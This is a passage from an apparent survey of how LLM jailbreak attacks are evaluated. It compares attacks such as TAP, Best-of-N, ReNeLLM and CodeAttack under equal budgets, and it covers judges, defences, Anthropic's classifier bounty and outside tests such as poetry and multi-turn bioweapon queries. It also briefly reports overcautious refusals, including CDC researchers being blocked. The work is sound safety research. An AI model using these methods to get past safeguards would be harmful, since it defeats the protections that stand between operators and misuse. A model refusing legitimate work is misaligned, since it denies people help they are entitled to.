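*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (September 2026) found that StrongREJECT performed consistently well on two datasets. StrongREJECT and JADES, which splits a request into smaller criteria and scores each one, were among the strongest methods, and HarmBench's classifier was competitive. This is hard to reconcile with the JailMeter tests, in which StrongREJECT missed three out of four successful attacks. However, the two studies used different replies, and a rubric's accuracy also depends on the model that applies it, which was GPT-4o mini in the JailMeter tests. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a rubric validated with one model may not be accurate with another, so a paper that reports "StrongREJECT scores" needs to name the model that applied the rubric.

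## Comparison experiments: attacks under equal conditions

Success rates cannot be used to rank attacks unless the number of attempts is specified, because most attacks do better with more attempts and some improve faster than others. He and colleagues ran TAP and Best-of-N against Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. With five calls to the target model per request, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of requests and Best-of-N on 43.5%. With 100 calls, Best-of-N succeeded on 96.0% and TAP on 91.5%. Nguyen and colleagues also reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing the number of attempts allowed.

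### What to hold equal

Calls to the target model are easy to count, but this count excludes the work an attack does elsewhere, so calls to the attacker model need a separate count.

Measuring computation would combine the work of the target, the attacker model and the judge in one number. He et al. object that attacks using equal computation can involve very different amounts of contact with the provider.

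Money and time matter to a real attacker, but prices change, and running time depends on the hardware and on how many calls run at once. Token counts and running times can also rank attacks differently. Xu and colleagues recorded the tokens and time that 13 attacks used per request on Llama 3 8B, including those used by any attacker model. PAIR used about 74,000 tokens and took 112 seconds, while AutoDAN-Turbo used 57,000 tokens but took 428 seconds. Token use ranged from fewer than 900 for CodeAttack to about 444,000 for the random search of Andriushchenko and colleagues.

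### Eleven attacks with up to 100 target calls

In August 2026, He and colleagues applied their protocol, Fair-ASR, to 11 attacks. Three were sets of fixed templates, one was Best-of-N, and seven used an attacker model. For each of 200 HarmBench requests, an attack could call the target model up to 100 times and stopped at its first success. Refusals, blocked prompts and warm-up calls counted toward the limit.

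The targets were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and GPT-4o, all at temperature zero. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, wrote the prompts for the model-driven attacks. Llama Guard 4, a guard classifier, judged the replies. The table gives averages over the five targets.

| Attack | Type | Success rate | Average target calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttack | 8 templates | 90.7% | Not reported |
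| CipherChat | 5 templates | 88.5% | Not reported |
| DeepInception | 8 templates | 24.1% | Not reported |
| Best-of-N | Repeated sampling | 81.3% | 42.5 |
| ReNeLLM | Model-driven | 98.7% | 3.9 |
| TAP | Model-driven | 70.3% | 40.3 |
| Rainbow Teaming | Model-driven | 65.9% | 48.8 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Model-driven | 61.7% | 51.2 |
| PAIR | Model-driven | 60.8% | 47.8 |
| GPTFuzzer | Model-driven | 43.7% | 62.4 |
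| AutoDAN | Model-driven | 27.7% | 80.4 |

Averaged by type, the templates succeeded on 68% of requests, the model-driven attacks on 61% and Best-of-N on 81%. The first two averages are not very informative, because success rates within each type range from under 30% to over 90%. Still, CodeAttack's eight fixed prompts beat six of the seven attacks that used a language model to search for better prompts.

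Luo and Han found a similar result with different requests, a different judge and six target models. Their best template attack averaged a 92.5% success rate with 36 queries per request. ReNeLLM, again the best model-driven attack, averaged 76.2% with 80 queries per request.

Best-of-N outperformed TAP overall because of its results on two of the five targets, the gpt-oss models. It succeeded on 92% and 71% of requests against these models, compared with 58% and 22.5% for TAP. On GPT-4o, TAP succeeded on 85% of requests and Best-of-N on 54.5%, and five of the seven model-driven attacks did better than Best-of-N. On both Llama models, the success rates of Best-of-N and TAP were within five percentage points of each other.

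Some rankings depended on the call budget. On 100 requests from JailbreakBench, averaged over the same targets, TAP led Best-of-N by 45.2% to 38.4% after ten calls, the two were level at 59.6% after 30, and Best-of-N led by 78.6% to 71.6% after 100. Excluding the templates, PAIR ranked last of the eight attacks after one call, third after five and sixth after 100. ReNeLLM ranked first at every budget that He and colleagues listed.

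### What the average number of target calls measures

The average number of target calls counts the full budget B for each request on which the attack fails. It can be calculated from the success rates at smaller budgets:

average target calls = B − (ASR@1 + ASR@2 + … + ASR@(B − 1)).

If B = 4 and the success rates after one, two and three calls are 20%, 40% and 60%, the measure is 4 − (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6) = 2.8. It therefore summarises the whole curve of success against budget, and is lower for attacks that succeed early.

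A high average number of target calls can mean that an attack is slow or that it often fails. On GPT-4o, GPTFuzzer averaged 88.1 calls and Best-of-N 64.2. GPTFuzzer failed on 85% of requests, and these failures, at 100 calls each, contribute 85 calls to its average. The remaining 3.1 come from the 15% of requests on which it succeeded, so a success took about 21 calls on average. The same calculation gives about 34 for Best-of-N, so GPTFuzzer was faster when it succeeded, despite its higher overall average.

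### Fewer target calls, more attacker calls

ReNeLLM needed very few target calls partly because it did more work before making them. It uses the attacker model to rewrite the request and a separate filter to check that the new version keeps the harmful intent. If the check fails, it rewrites the request again. None of these steps calls the target.

He and colleagues measured the trade-off on Llama 3.1 8B with the JailbreakBench requests. For each attack, they found the smallest target-call budget needed to reach a given success rate, and the average number of attacker calls used within that budget.

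| Attack | Target-call budget for 60% success | Attacker calls | Target-call budget for 90% success | Attacker calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 1 | 17.5 | 4 | 30.3 |
| TAP | 8 | 16.6 | 89 | 58.5 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 11 | 7.5 | 82 | 20.0 |
| PAIR | 13 | 7.1 | Not reached | – |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 14 | 17.2 | Not reached | – |
| GPTFuzzer | 53 | 29.6 | Not reached | – |

No attack needed the fewest calls of both kinds at either level, but some were clearly inefficient. AutoDAN-Turbo needed more calls of both kinds than PAIR to reach 60%, and TAP needed more of both than Rainbow Teaming to reach 90%.

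An attacker who runs a small model at home would probably choose ReNeLLM, because the extra attacker calls cost little and no provider sees them. Someone who pays for each attacker call might prefer PAIR or Rainbow Teaming. The attacker call count excludes ReNeLLM's filter, so it understates that attack's total work.

The trade-off almost disappeared in another test, which used Mistral 7B as the attacker against Llama 3.1 70B with the HarmBench requests. To reach a 60% success rate, ReNeLLM had to be allowed one target call and PAIR seven, but both averaged about 3.8 attacker calls.

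### How well the results hold up

One guard classifier judged the whole main comparison, so its errors could favour attacks that produce a particular kind of reply. A second experiment by He and colleagues partly checks this by having GPT-4o judge the replies against a written rubric, with only the top score counted as a success. On the JailbreakBench requests, switching to this judge lowered CodeAttack's success rate from 89% to 86% on gpt-oss-20b and from 82% to 76% on gpt-oss-120b. Its high scores on those two models therefore don't seem to depend much on the judge. There is no equally direct check for Best-of-N, which produces many replies and so gives a judge more chances to mistake a failure for a success.

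Most of the targets in the main comparison were no longer frontier models by August 2026. The second experiment added three newer commercial models, with a limit of 20 calls to the target. The last column shows the mean StrongREJECT score over all requests, from 0 to 1.

| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Average success | Mean quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 31% | 54% | 21% | 35.3% | 0.329 |
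| TAP | 50% | 12% | 43% | 35.0% | 0.427 |
| CodeAttack | 33% | 11% | 11% | 18.3% | 0.102 |
| Best-of-N | 7% | 2% | 12% | 7.0% | 0.120 |

The results here give much less support to the claim that simple attacks remain competitive. CodeAttack succeeded about half as often as TAP, and Best-of-N about a fifth as often. Best-of-N might have improved with 100 calls, as it did on the older models. A rough extrapolation from its success rates at 10 and 20 calls, using the power law of Hughes and colleagues, gives about 17% at 100 calls, still well below TAP's rate at 20.

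The quality scores are another reason to doubt rankings based on success rate. ReNeLLM and TAP had nearly the same success rate, but the answers TAP elicited scored higher on quality. CodeAttack succeeded more than twice as often as Best-of-N, but its quality score was slightly lower.

He and colleagues ran this second experiment mainly to test a new attack of their own, which had the highest average success rate of the complete attacks. They had more reason to tune that attack than its rivals. In the main comparison, they also ran PAIR as a single search of up to 100 rounds. PAIR's designers had recommended many short searches, so PAIR might have ranked higher under its usual settings.

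Success rates also depend on the attacker model. Replacing Qwen2.5-7B with Mistral 7B raised AutoDAN's average success rate on HarmBench from 27.7% to 49.0% but lowered Rainbow Teaming's on JailbreakBench from 77.2% to 66.4%. Both attacker models are small, and a stronger one might improve the model-driven attacks more than these tests show.

Some results look unstable. Rainbow Teaming never succeeded on gpt-oss-120b with the HarmBench requests but succeeded on 47% of the JailbreakBench requests, with the same attacker model and judge. The paper also reports two success rates for Best-of-N on gpt-oss-20b, 92.0% in one table and 85.5% in another, for the same requests and judge. Changing the attacker model should not cause this difference, because Best-of-N does not use one. If the two rates come from separate runs, repeating an experiment can change a result by more than six percentage points.

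He and colleagues estimated uncertainty for two targets by resampling the requests 2,000 times, and the curves kept their broad shapes. This shows that a few unusual requests did not produce the pattern, but it does not measure variation between runs or errors by the judge. At 100 calls on Llama 3.1 8B, Best-of-N and TAP differ by nine requests out of 200, so their order there is less certain than TAP's larger lead at five calls.

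### Why success per call does not predict success at scale

If an attack succeeds on an average of 1% of calls, making 100 independent calls per request will break about 63% of requests, but only if every request has the same chance. If half the requests have a 2% chance per call and the other half have none, the average is still 1%, but 100 calls per request will break only about 43% of them.

In general, let pᵢ be the chance that one call succeeds on request i. The expected success rate after N calls is the average of

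1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ

over all requests. For a given average pᵢ, this is highest when all the requests are equally difficult, because each extra call on an easy request is more likely to repeat an earlier success.

The effect was large when Luo and Han repeated unaltered requests. On Claude Sonnet 4, 5% of the requests succeeded within five calls. If all 100 requests had been equally easy, about 56% should have succeeded within 80 calls, but only 9% did. On GPT-4o, 7% succeeded within five calls and 11% within 80, compared with the 69% expected if all had been equally easy. Most of the unaltered requests evidently had almost no chance of success.

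When success is uneven across requests, the ranking of two attacks can also reverse as the number of calls grows. Suppose attack A has a 20% chance per call on a tenth of the requests and no chance on the others, while attack B has a 1% chance on every request. With one call per request, A succeeds on an average of 2% of requests and B on 1%. After 100 calls per request, A has succeeded on about 10% of requests and B on about 63%.

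*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) addresses this by giving each request its own probability, drawn from a beta distribution. This is a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. An evaluator makes a few attempts per request, fits α and β to the results, and uses the fitted curve to estimate success with a larger budget. The expected rate is

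ASR@N = 1 − B(α, β + N) / B(α, β),

where B here denotes the beta function, not the attack budget. The next table compares two such distributions with the earlier examples. The average success per call is 1% in every row.

| Chances per call | After 10 calls | After 100 calls | After 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every request | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| Beta distribution, α = 1 and β = 99 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
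| 2% for half the requests, none for the rest | 9% | 43% | 50% |
| Beta distribution, α = 0.1 and β = 9.9 | 7% | 22% | 37% |

The first three cases are almost impossible to tell apart after ten calls but differ enormously after 1,000. The accuracy of a fitted curve therefore depends on what it assumes about the hardest requests. A beta distribution assumes that every request has some chance of success, so it always predicts that the success rate will eventually approach 100%. A few attempts per request are not enough to determine whether a request that has never succeeded has a one in 10,000 chance or none.

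### Measures beyond the success rate

Xu and colleagues compared 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025, using 200 HarmBench requests. They also tested five defences. They report four judges in their summary, but their detailed results cover seven. GPT-4o and a guard model judged the replies, and people decided the cases where the two disagreed.

Every attack was tested with the same requests and judges, but the budgets differed. Each attack kept the settings from its original paper, except that conversations were limited to 20 turns. Best-of-N came last, succeeding on 18.1% of requests, whereas it came fourth of 11 in Fair-ASR. Its budget was evidently small, since it used about 29,000 tokens per request on Llama 3 8B. That would be fewer than three tokens per copy if it had made the 10,000 copies that Hughes and colleagues allowed.

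The benchmark's other measures are more useful than its success rates and sometimes contradict them. The table shows eight of the attacks. ActorBreaker spreads the request over a conversation, and PAP rewrites it using persuasion techniques.

| Attack | Average success | Concentration | Success after transfer | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 66.6% | 0.12 | 32.3% | 0.44 |
| ActorBreaker | 61.4% | 0.11 | 30.6% | 0.15 |
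| Random search (Andriushchenko and colleagues) | 57.7% | 0.16 | 43.4% | 0.03 |
| CodeAttack | 54.6% | 0.11 | 18.0% | 0.06 |
| GPTFuzzer | 52.2% | 0.14 | 7.8% | 0.24 |
| PAIR | 50.2% | 0.12 | 28.4% | 0.31 |
| PAP | 48.6% | 0.12 | 35.8% | 0.20 |
| Best-of-N | 18.1% | 0.16 | 4.1% | 0.16 |

**Concentration** measures whether an attack's successes come from a few models. It is the sum of the squares of each model's share of the total success. With ten models, it ranges from 0.10 (equal success on all) to 1 (success on only one). ActorBreaker and the random search have similar average success rates, but the random search's success is more concentrated. ActorBreaker's success rate ranged from 25% to 79.5% across the models. The random search averaged 57.7%, succeeding on at least 91% of requests against six models and on 5% or less against the other four.

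**Transfer** is success on a model other than the one the attacker prepared the prompts on. GPTFuzzer had a slightly higher average success rate than PAP, but its prompts transferred less than a quarter as often. Xu and colleagues also divide the success rate on the new model by the rate on the original one. DrAttack, which splits a request into parts, had the highest ratio, 2.62, mainly because it had done so badly on the original models. Its prompts succeeded only 11.4% of the time after transfer.

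**Instability** is the standard deviation of the outcomes when an attack generates ten prompts for the same question, averaged over 12 questions. An attack that works half the time gets the worst score. A score of 0 can mean that all ten prompts succeeded or that all ten failed, so readers also need the success rate to tell which. ReNeLLM had the highest average success rate and was also the least stable.

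#### Defences and judges

For each defence, Xu and colleagues report the share of previously successful attacks that it stopped. Hidden State Guard, which checks the model's internal activations for signs of a jailbreak, stopped at least 96% of successes for 11 attacks on both Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. It stopped only 32% to 46% of successes for ActorBreaker and 20% to 49% for MultiJail, which translates requests into other languages. On Llama 3 8B, LlamaGuard stopped every success of the random search but none of PAIR's. A safety reminder in the system prompt stopped 96% of the random search's successes on Llama 3 8B but only 16% on Mistral 7B. A defence's result against one attack is therefore poor evidence of how well it will stop another. The tests used existing attacks, and an attacker who knew which defence was in place could design a new one against it.

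The benchmark scores judges partly by how far the attack success rate they produce differs from the rate based on human labels. A judge made of several cooperating models differed by only 0.34 percentage points, compared with 8.33 points for LlamaGuard, but used about 18 times as many tokens. Opposite errors cancel out in this measure, so a judge that wrongly counts ten replies as successful attacks and ten others as failed ones still gets a perfect score.

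#### Newer models and unstable results

Average success over the 13 attacks was 16.8% on OpenAI's o1-mini and 23.2% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, against 59.2% on the older GPT-3.5. Release date alone does not explain the difference, since average success was above 61% on DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B. To test whether the newer models might have seen HarmBench in training, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned two older models on it. Average success against those models fell to 32.1%, compared with 19.8% for o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Exposure to the benchmark probably explains part of the improvement, but not all of it.

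Individual results are less reliable than these averages. The random search succeeded on none of the HarmBench requests against Qwen2.5-Max but on 74% of a newly written set. The paper gives PAIR's success rate against Mistral 7B on HarmBench as 79.5% in one place and 96% in another.

### The same attack under different system prompts

Even when comparisons use the same budget and judge, the target's system prompt can differ. Park and colleagues found that personality prompts raised one attack's success rate from 2% to 58%. They also tested 15 role prompts that users had shared online. In a setting where the attack succeeded 14% of the time by default, a philosophy tutor prompt raised the rate by 50 percentage points, and a performance engineer prompt lowered it by 10.

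The exact wording of a personality prompt seems to matter less than its meaning. The researchers wrote ten paraphrases of each prompt and tested them on Llama 2 13B with one attack. On average, the five personalities kept the same order by success rate, and the choice of personality accounted for about 74% of the variation in success rates. This order applies only to that model and attack.

Park and colleagues propose reporting this variation with an indicator equal to 1 − 2 × the standard deviation of the success rates across system prompts. Under default conditions, one attack had similar success rates on Llama 3 8B (88%) and Llama 3.1 8B (90%). But their indicators were 0.881 and 0.621, because success ranged from 72% to 88% on the first model and from 38% to 90% on the second. Like the instability score of Xu and colleagues, the indicator measures consistency rather than safety. Vicuna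 had the highest indicator, 0.977, although the attack succeeded on it at least 94% of the time.

The experiment probably underestimates what an attacker could do under an unfamiliar system prompt, because Park and colleagues prepared every jailbreak prompt under the default conditions and then reused it unchanged. One attack's success rate fell from 54% to 2%, but this might mean only that the old prompts didn't suit the new system prompt. An attacker who searched again under the new system prompt could recover some of the loss.

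## Observation of deployed chatbots

Laboratory comparisons fix the requests, the judge and the budget, and often test a chat model without its provider's filters. A deployed service has those filters, may treat some accounts more strictly than others, and can change without notice. Its attackers choose their own requests and stop when they like. Evidence about deployed services comes mainly from prompts that users have posted, people whom companies paid to attack the services, outside testers and the developers' own reports.

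### Prompts that users share

*Do Anything Now* (2023) describes the first wave of shared jailbreak prompts, based on 1,405 prompts collected from 14 sources on four platforms. It identifies 803 user accounts that took part in creating and sharing such prompts, as well as 131 jailbreak communities. Over more than 100 days, 28 accounts curated an average of nine prompts each, so about 3% of the accounts may have handled up to 18% of the collection.

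The prompts averaged 555 tokens, one and a half times the length of ordinary prompts, and often combined several techniques. The best ones succeeded almost every time against the chat models of 2023, although the same models resisted forbidden questions asked plainly. These were the most effective of 1,405 prompts, and a typical one may have done much worse, as the average template did in tests by Chao and colleagues. The result is also dated, since OpenAI and other companies were already acting against shared prompts in 2023, and Luo and Han found that by 2026 DAN hardly worked on newer models.

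Hong and colleagues later assembled a collection more than 300 times as large. It is probably more useful for testing a defence than for learning which prompts people use. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) examined how people write jailbreak prompts and found patterns new to its researchers. The researchers argue that ordinary people can attack chat models more easily than they could image classifiers, because the attack can consist of normal, meaningful sentences.

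Public collections probably leave out many of the prompts that work best at any given time. According to The Indian Express, some people who discover a jailbreak keep it private so that the company won't close the loophole before they can use it.

### The Constitutional Classifiers bounty

Anthropic paid outsiders to attack one of its systems and published an unusually detailed account in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The system was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two guard classifiers, one that screened the input and one that scored the reply as the model produced it and could stop it partway. Both classifiers had learned from synthetic examples that a language model generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. The exercise covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

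Anthropic tested the classifiers through a bug bounty, a programme that rewards people for reporting flaws, run with the company HackerOne. About 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405. Sharma and colleagues counted 183 as active because they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Participants knew how the system was built. They received ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a report, depending on how many it answered.

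A universal jailbreak had to work on all ten questions, a stricter requirement than in most benchmarks. But each answer needed only half the detail that an unrestricted model, one without safety training, would give, which is a looser standard than most. A language model measured detail by comparing each answer with a list of points that an unrestricted model usually makes. If an unrestricted model's lemonade recipe typically covered eight of the listed points, an answer covering four would pass. For most of the programme, participants learned which of their answers had passed and could try once more. A real attacker who lacked the expertise to check the answers would not have had this help.

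#### Hours and results

Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the attack (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), or about 26 hours per active participant. They calculated the total from usage logs and calibrated it against participants' self-reported hours, which may make it too high.

None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, but nine passed on at least seven. When Sharma and colleagues instead required about as much detail as an unrestricted model gives, no report passed on more than five questions, and no participant passed on more than six across all their reports. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

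The result depends heavily on the requirement that a universal jailbreak work on all ten questions. At the half-detail threshold, only four reports contained answers to the hardest question, while more than 30 contained answers to the easiest. If the rules had required success on only seven questions, the exercise would have produced nine universal jailbreaks.

Another reported jailbreak at first seemed to succeed on everything. Anthropic traced this to a programming error that let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the reply, and did not count it against the classifiers. This is reasonable in a test of classifiers, but which component failed makes no difference to someone attacking the whole service.

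The system also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, which was too much for any company to deploy it in that form. The bounty therefore shows that a very cautious filter can withstand 183 people for a while, but not that a usable filter can.

#### What the successful reports did

Many of the highest-scoring reports seem to have exploited the grading more than they defeated the safeguards. Some reworded the question until it was close to harmless. Others drew out very long replies, which matched points on the grading list because of their length. Sharma and colleagues think many of these high-scoring answers were much less useful than an unrestricted model's.

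They then took a random tenth of the participants' prompts and sent them to several versions of the system:

| System | Share of prompts that drew a passing answer |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | About 16% |
| Model with safety training | About 14% |
| The same, with the input classifier | 2% |
| The same, with both classifiers | 0.5% |

Most surprisingly, even the model in the first row, which had no training to refuse, gave no passing answer to 84% of the prompts, probably because participants had changed the question so much while disguising it. The classifiers reduced success from 14% to 0.5%, but participants had written these prompts against a model with classifiers. Without them, participants would presumably have written plainer prompts and succeeded more than 14% of the time.

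Sharma and colleagues also consider how much partial success helps an attacker. In their model, which they call illustrative, the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a long process, and gets partial information otherwise. If every step needed a detailed answer, the chance of completing ten steps would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard. An attacker who could retry a failed step, or find the answer elsewhere, would do better.

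#### What happened to the classifiers afterwards

The same team built a version for chemical weapons that required less computation. It increased refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. It blocked over 95% of automated jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from its training, whereas the model's safety training alone blocked 14%. No human participants had attacked this version, so its robustness against determined people was less certain than that of the earlier version, which was impractical to deploy.

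In *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, Anthropic says that the first generation "came close" to preventing universal jailbreaks. This assessment is more modest than the bounty's result. Other researchers have since reported that attackers can defeat deployed guard classifiers using only the knowledge of whether a request was blocked. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe an enhanced system as robust enough for production, while needing much less computation and producing fewer refusals than earlier defences.

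### Tests by outsiders

Outside testers usually have less time than the bounty's participants and apply a looser criterion, and they report much higher success rates.

In 2025, researchers from the technology company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania spent less than $50 attacking six models. The Indian Express reports that their misinformation prompts succeeded every time against models from Meta and DeepSeek and more than 80% of the time against those from Google and OpenAI. The low cost is the more useful finding because it means money is hardly an obstacle, though the figure presumably excludes the researchers' time.

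Researchers in Italy got past the safety controls of 31 AI systems by rewriting forbidden requests as poetry. Piercosma Bisconti, one of the researchers, told the newspaper that poetry is only one example and that nearly any change of style might work. This fits the idea of mismatched generalisation. However, the number of systems doesn't show how often the attack succeeded on each one, because a system that failed on one poem in 50 would count the same as a system that failed on every poem. The result is good evidence that many developers' models share the weakness, but weak evidence of how serious it is in any of them.

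Cisco's researchers ran another test in July 2026, this time of conversations about biological weapons. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they obtained information from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by steering the conversation gradually. That is half the number of turns that Russinovich and colleagues allowed Crescendo. No model resisted completely, and success rates reached 88%. However, that figure is the worst case, and "information about biological weapons" can mean anything from a textbook fact to a usable protocol. Many answers of the first kind would not have qualified for Anthropic's bounty.

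Constantin also reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. Refusing more requests usually lowers an attack success rate like the one Cisco reported, but it also means refusing some people who have good reasons to ask.

Developers sometimes leave a known weakness open because closing it might also block legitimate use. The security company LayerX found that a few simple sentences were enough to make Claude attack a computer network, and told Anthropic. The loophole was still there weeks later, according to The Indian Express, which notes that closing it might also stop companies from testing their own defences. A tester would record such a case as a successful jailbreak, though the developer might accept the weakness in order to serve legitimate customers.

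#### Claude Fable 5

Two outside accounts of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, illustrate how differently people can test the same model.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Fable 5 and an older model, Opus 4.8, with four families of automated attack. It made hundreds of thousands of attempts, averaging at least 25 for each of 7,826 disallowed requests in ten categories of harm. Three judge models then re-examined every apparent success and decided by majority vote. Both models resisted most attacks but were more vulnerable than the overall figures suggested.

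A second check by three judges is a sensible precaution with so many attempts. If each judge wrongly passed 10% of failures, and their errors were independent, a majority would wrongly pass only 2.8%. But language models tend to misjudge the same replies, so the real improvement is probably smaller. The second check also can't recover successes that the first one missed.

Shortly after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have "liberated" Fable 5. SecurityWeek reports that Pliny described using several cooperating agents to write the prompts, and published screenshots as evidence that the model had given useful answers on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak.

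Both sides could be right by their own definitions. Fable 5 automatically sends sensitive cybersecurity and biology requests to the less capable Opus 4.8, as SecurityWeek explains, so an answer may not come from the model the attacker was targeting. An answer about chemistry may also be useful without breaking the policy. Readers can't tell from screenshots which model answered, whether the answer broke the policy, or how many attempts failed.

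### Developers' figures for GPT-6 Astra

Developers publish a system card, a report on testing and safeguards, with each major model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers four kinds of jailbreak test, each with a different attacker.

| Test | Attacker | What the attacker saw | Production filters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | Models that wrote attacks on earlier GPT models | Nothing from Astra | Off | Astra refused 91.5% to 98.3%, depending on the category |
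| Conversations | Automated attackers that adapt to replies | Astra's replies | Off | More robust than earlier models |
| Internal red-teaming | Largely automated search | Often the model's private reasoning and the filters' policies, as well as its replies | On | New jailbreaks, which OpenAI then acted to block |
| Outside red-teaming | Four private firms, using people and automated tools | Replies, and which stage of the filters blocked a request | On | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |

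No row describes an ordinary customer, who faces the filters and sees only the reply or a refusal. The first two tests are easier for the attacker because the filters are off, and the last two are easier because the attacker sees more. But real attackers outnumber the four firms and can continue after the launch date.

#### The fixed prompts

OpenAI reports these refusal rates on the fixed prompts:

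| Category | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

The choice of prompts exaggerates the very large measured improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship. OpenAI had instructed its attacker models to write prompts that would defeat earlier models, and it warns that those models' low scores are therefore to be expected. Suppose two equally robust models each answer a random 10% of attack prompts. If a tester keeps only the prompts that defeated the first model, the first will refuse none of them and the second will refuse 90%, so the second will seem far safer.

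Other evidence suggests that Astra's improvement is real. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that it had not used to generate training data, so Astra could not simply have memorised that attacker's habits. Astra also did better in the conversation test, whose attackers were quite different from those used in training. In that test, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts, so the model's score is one minus the attacker's success rate within n attempts. This is a much more demanding measure than the average refusal rate.

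OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the model's release, cited the cybersecurity figures of 91.5% and 59% as evidence of progress. At a refusal rate of 91.5%, 8.5% of these prompts still work on the model without its filters, which are meant to stop most of them. If an attacker could try eight of these prompts on the same request, and their successes were independent, the chance of at least one success against the unfiltered model would be about 51%.

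OpenAI notes that some of the higher scores of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, may come from refusing too many requests in general, including legitimate ones.

#### Red-teaming with the filters on

One measured part of OpenAI's internal search for new jailbreaks took an estimated 200,000 hours on a standard graphics processor, not counting the attacker models. The search found jailbreaks that made the service help develop software exploits, even though attacks from earlier testing periods no longer produced any that qualified. OpenAI introduced measures against the new jailbreaks and continues to test them. It says some universal jailbreaks are likely to exist for any model of this kind, and it aims to make finding them require substantial resources.

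The four outside firms' jailbreaks had to meet a two-part criterion. A jailbreak first had to get help that OpenAI's policy is meant to block. If it did, OpenAI then checked how much of the model's ability survived, since a jailbreak can make the model's answers worse. The firms may therefore have found jailbreaks that got past a filter but produced little of use, even though none met the full criterion.

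SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that studies biological risks, tested a version of Astra with safeguards on its own set of questions. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and answered 95.3% of harmless ones, compared with 66.2% and 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refused a smaller share of SecureBio's requests than of OpenAI's adversarial biology prompts, of which it refused 97% or more, even though it had safeguards in SecureBio's test and no filters in OpenAI's. The most likely explanation is that the two organisations differ on which requests a model should refuse. SecureBio has said that the answers it counts as failures vary considerably in risk.

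OpenAI also used 1,810 attacks from an arena run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems. An estimated 8.5% of attacks on Astra succeeded within 15 attempts per scenario, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These were indirect prompt injections, so the results don't measure how well Astra resists jailbreaking by its own user.

### Developers' figures for Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak against the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic considers these safeguards about as robust as those on the earlier Claude Fable 5.1. It is temporarily using a wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it works to reduce false alarms.

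This claim covers only the worst kind of failure, so it doesn't rule out less severe jailbreaks. It also depends on Anthropic's severity scale. In September 2026 OpenAI was still working with industry partners to define a common rating system, so "critical" at one company can't yet be compared with "no jailbreak that met the criteria" at another.

Other results in the card are mixed. In tests with single harmful requests, Opus 5.5 gave harmless responses slightly less often than Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal drugs. In multi-turn tests, it did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. In agentic tests without the additional safeguards used in production, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. An average over all harms could hide these differences.

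Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that the deployed service sends most cybersecurity tasks to the older Opus 4.8. An attacker therefore has to avoid this rerouting as well as a refusal. The release also prevents newer API accounts from editing Claude's earlier context. Anthropic introduced this restriction to stop competitors from copying the model, but it might also hinder jailbreaks that rewrite the earlier conversation.

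### Whether people still do better than automated attackers

Rando and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that human experts were finding better jailbreaks than optimisers could. Newer evidence makes this less certain as a general rule, but it doesn't establish that optimisers find better ones.

The best evidence for automated attackers comes from OpenAI's tests of Astra. OpenAI's largely automated internal search found new jailbreaks, while four experienced firms found none that met a two-part criterion. But much of the internal search had access to the model's private reasoning and the filters' policies, which OpenAI says made discovery easier. The firms saw only where a request was blocked. OpenAI may also have fixed some weaknesses before the firms reached them, and it doesn't describe the internal finds by the same criterion. An automated attacker with the firms' access might also have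 found nothing.

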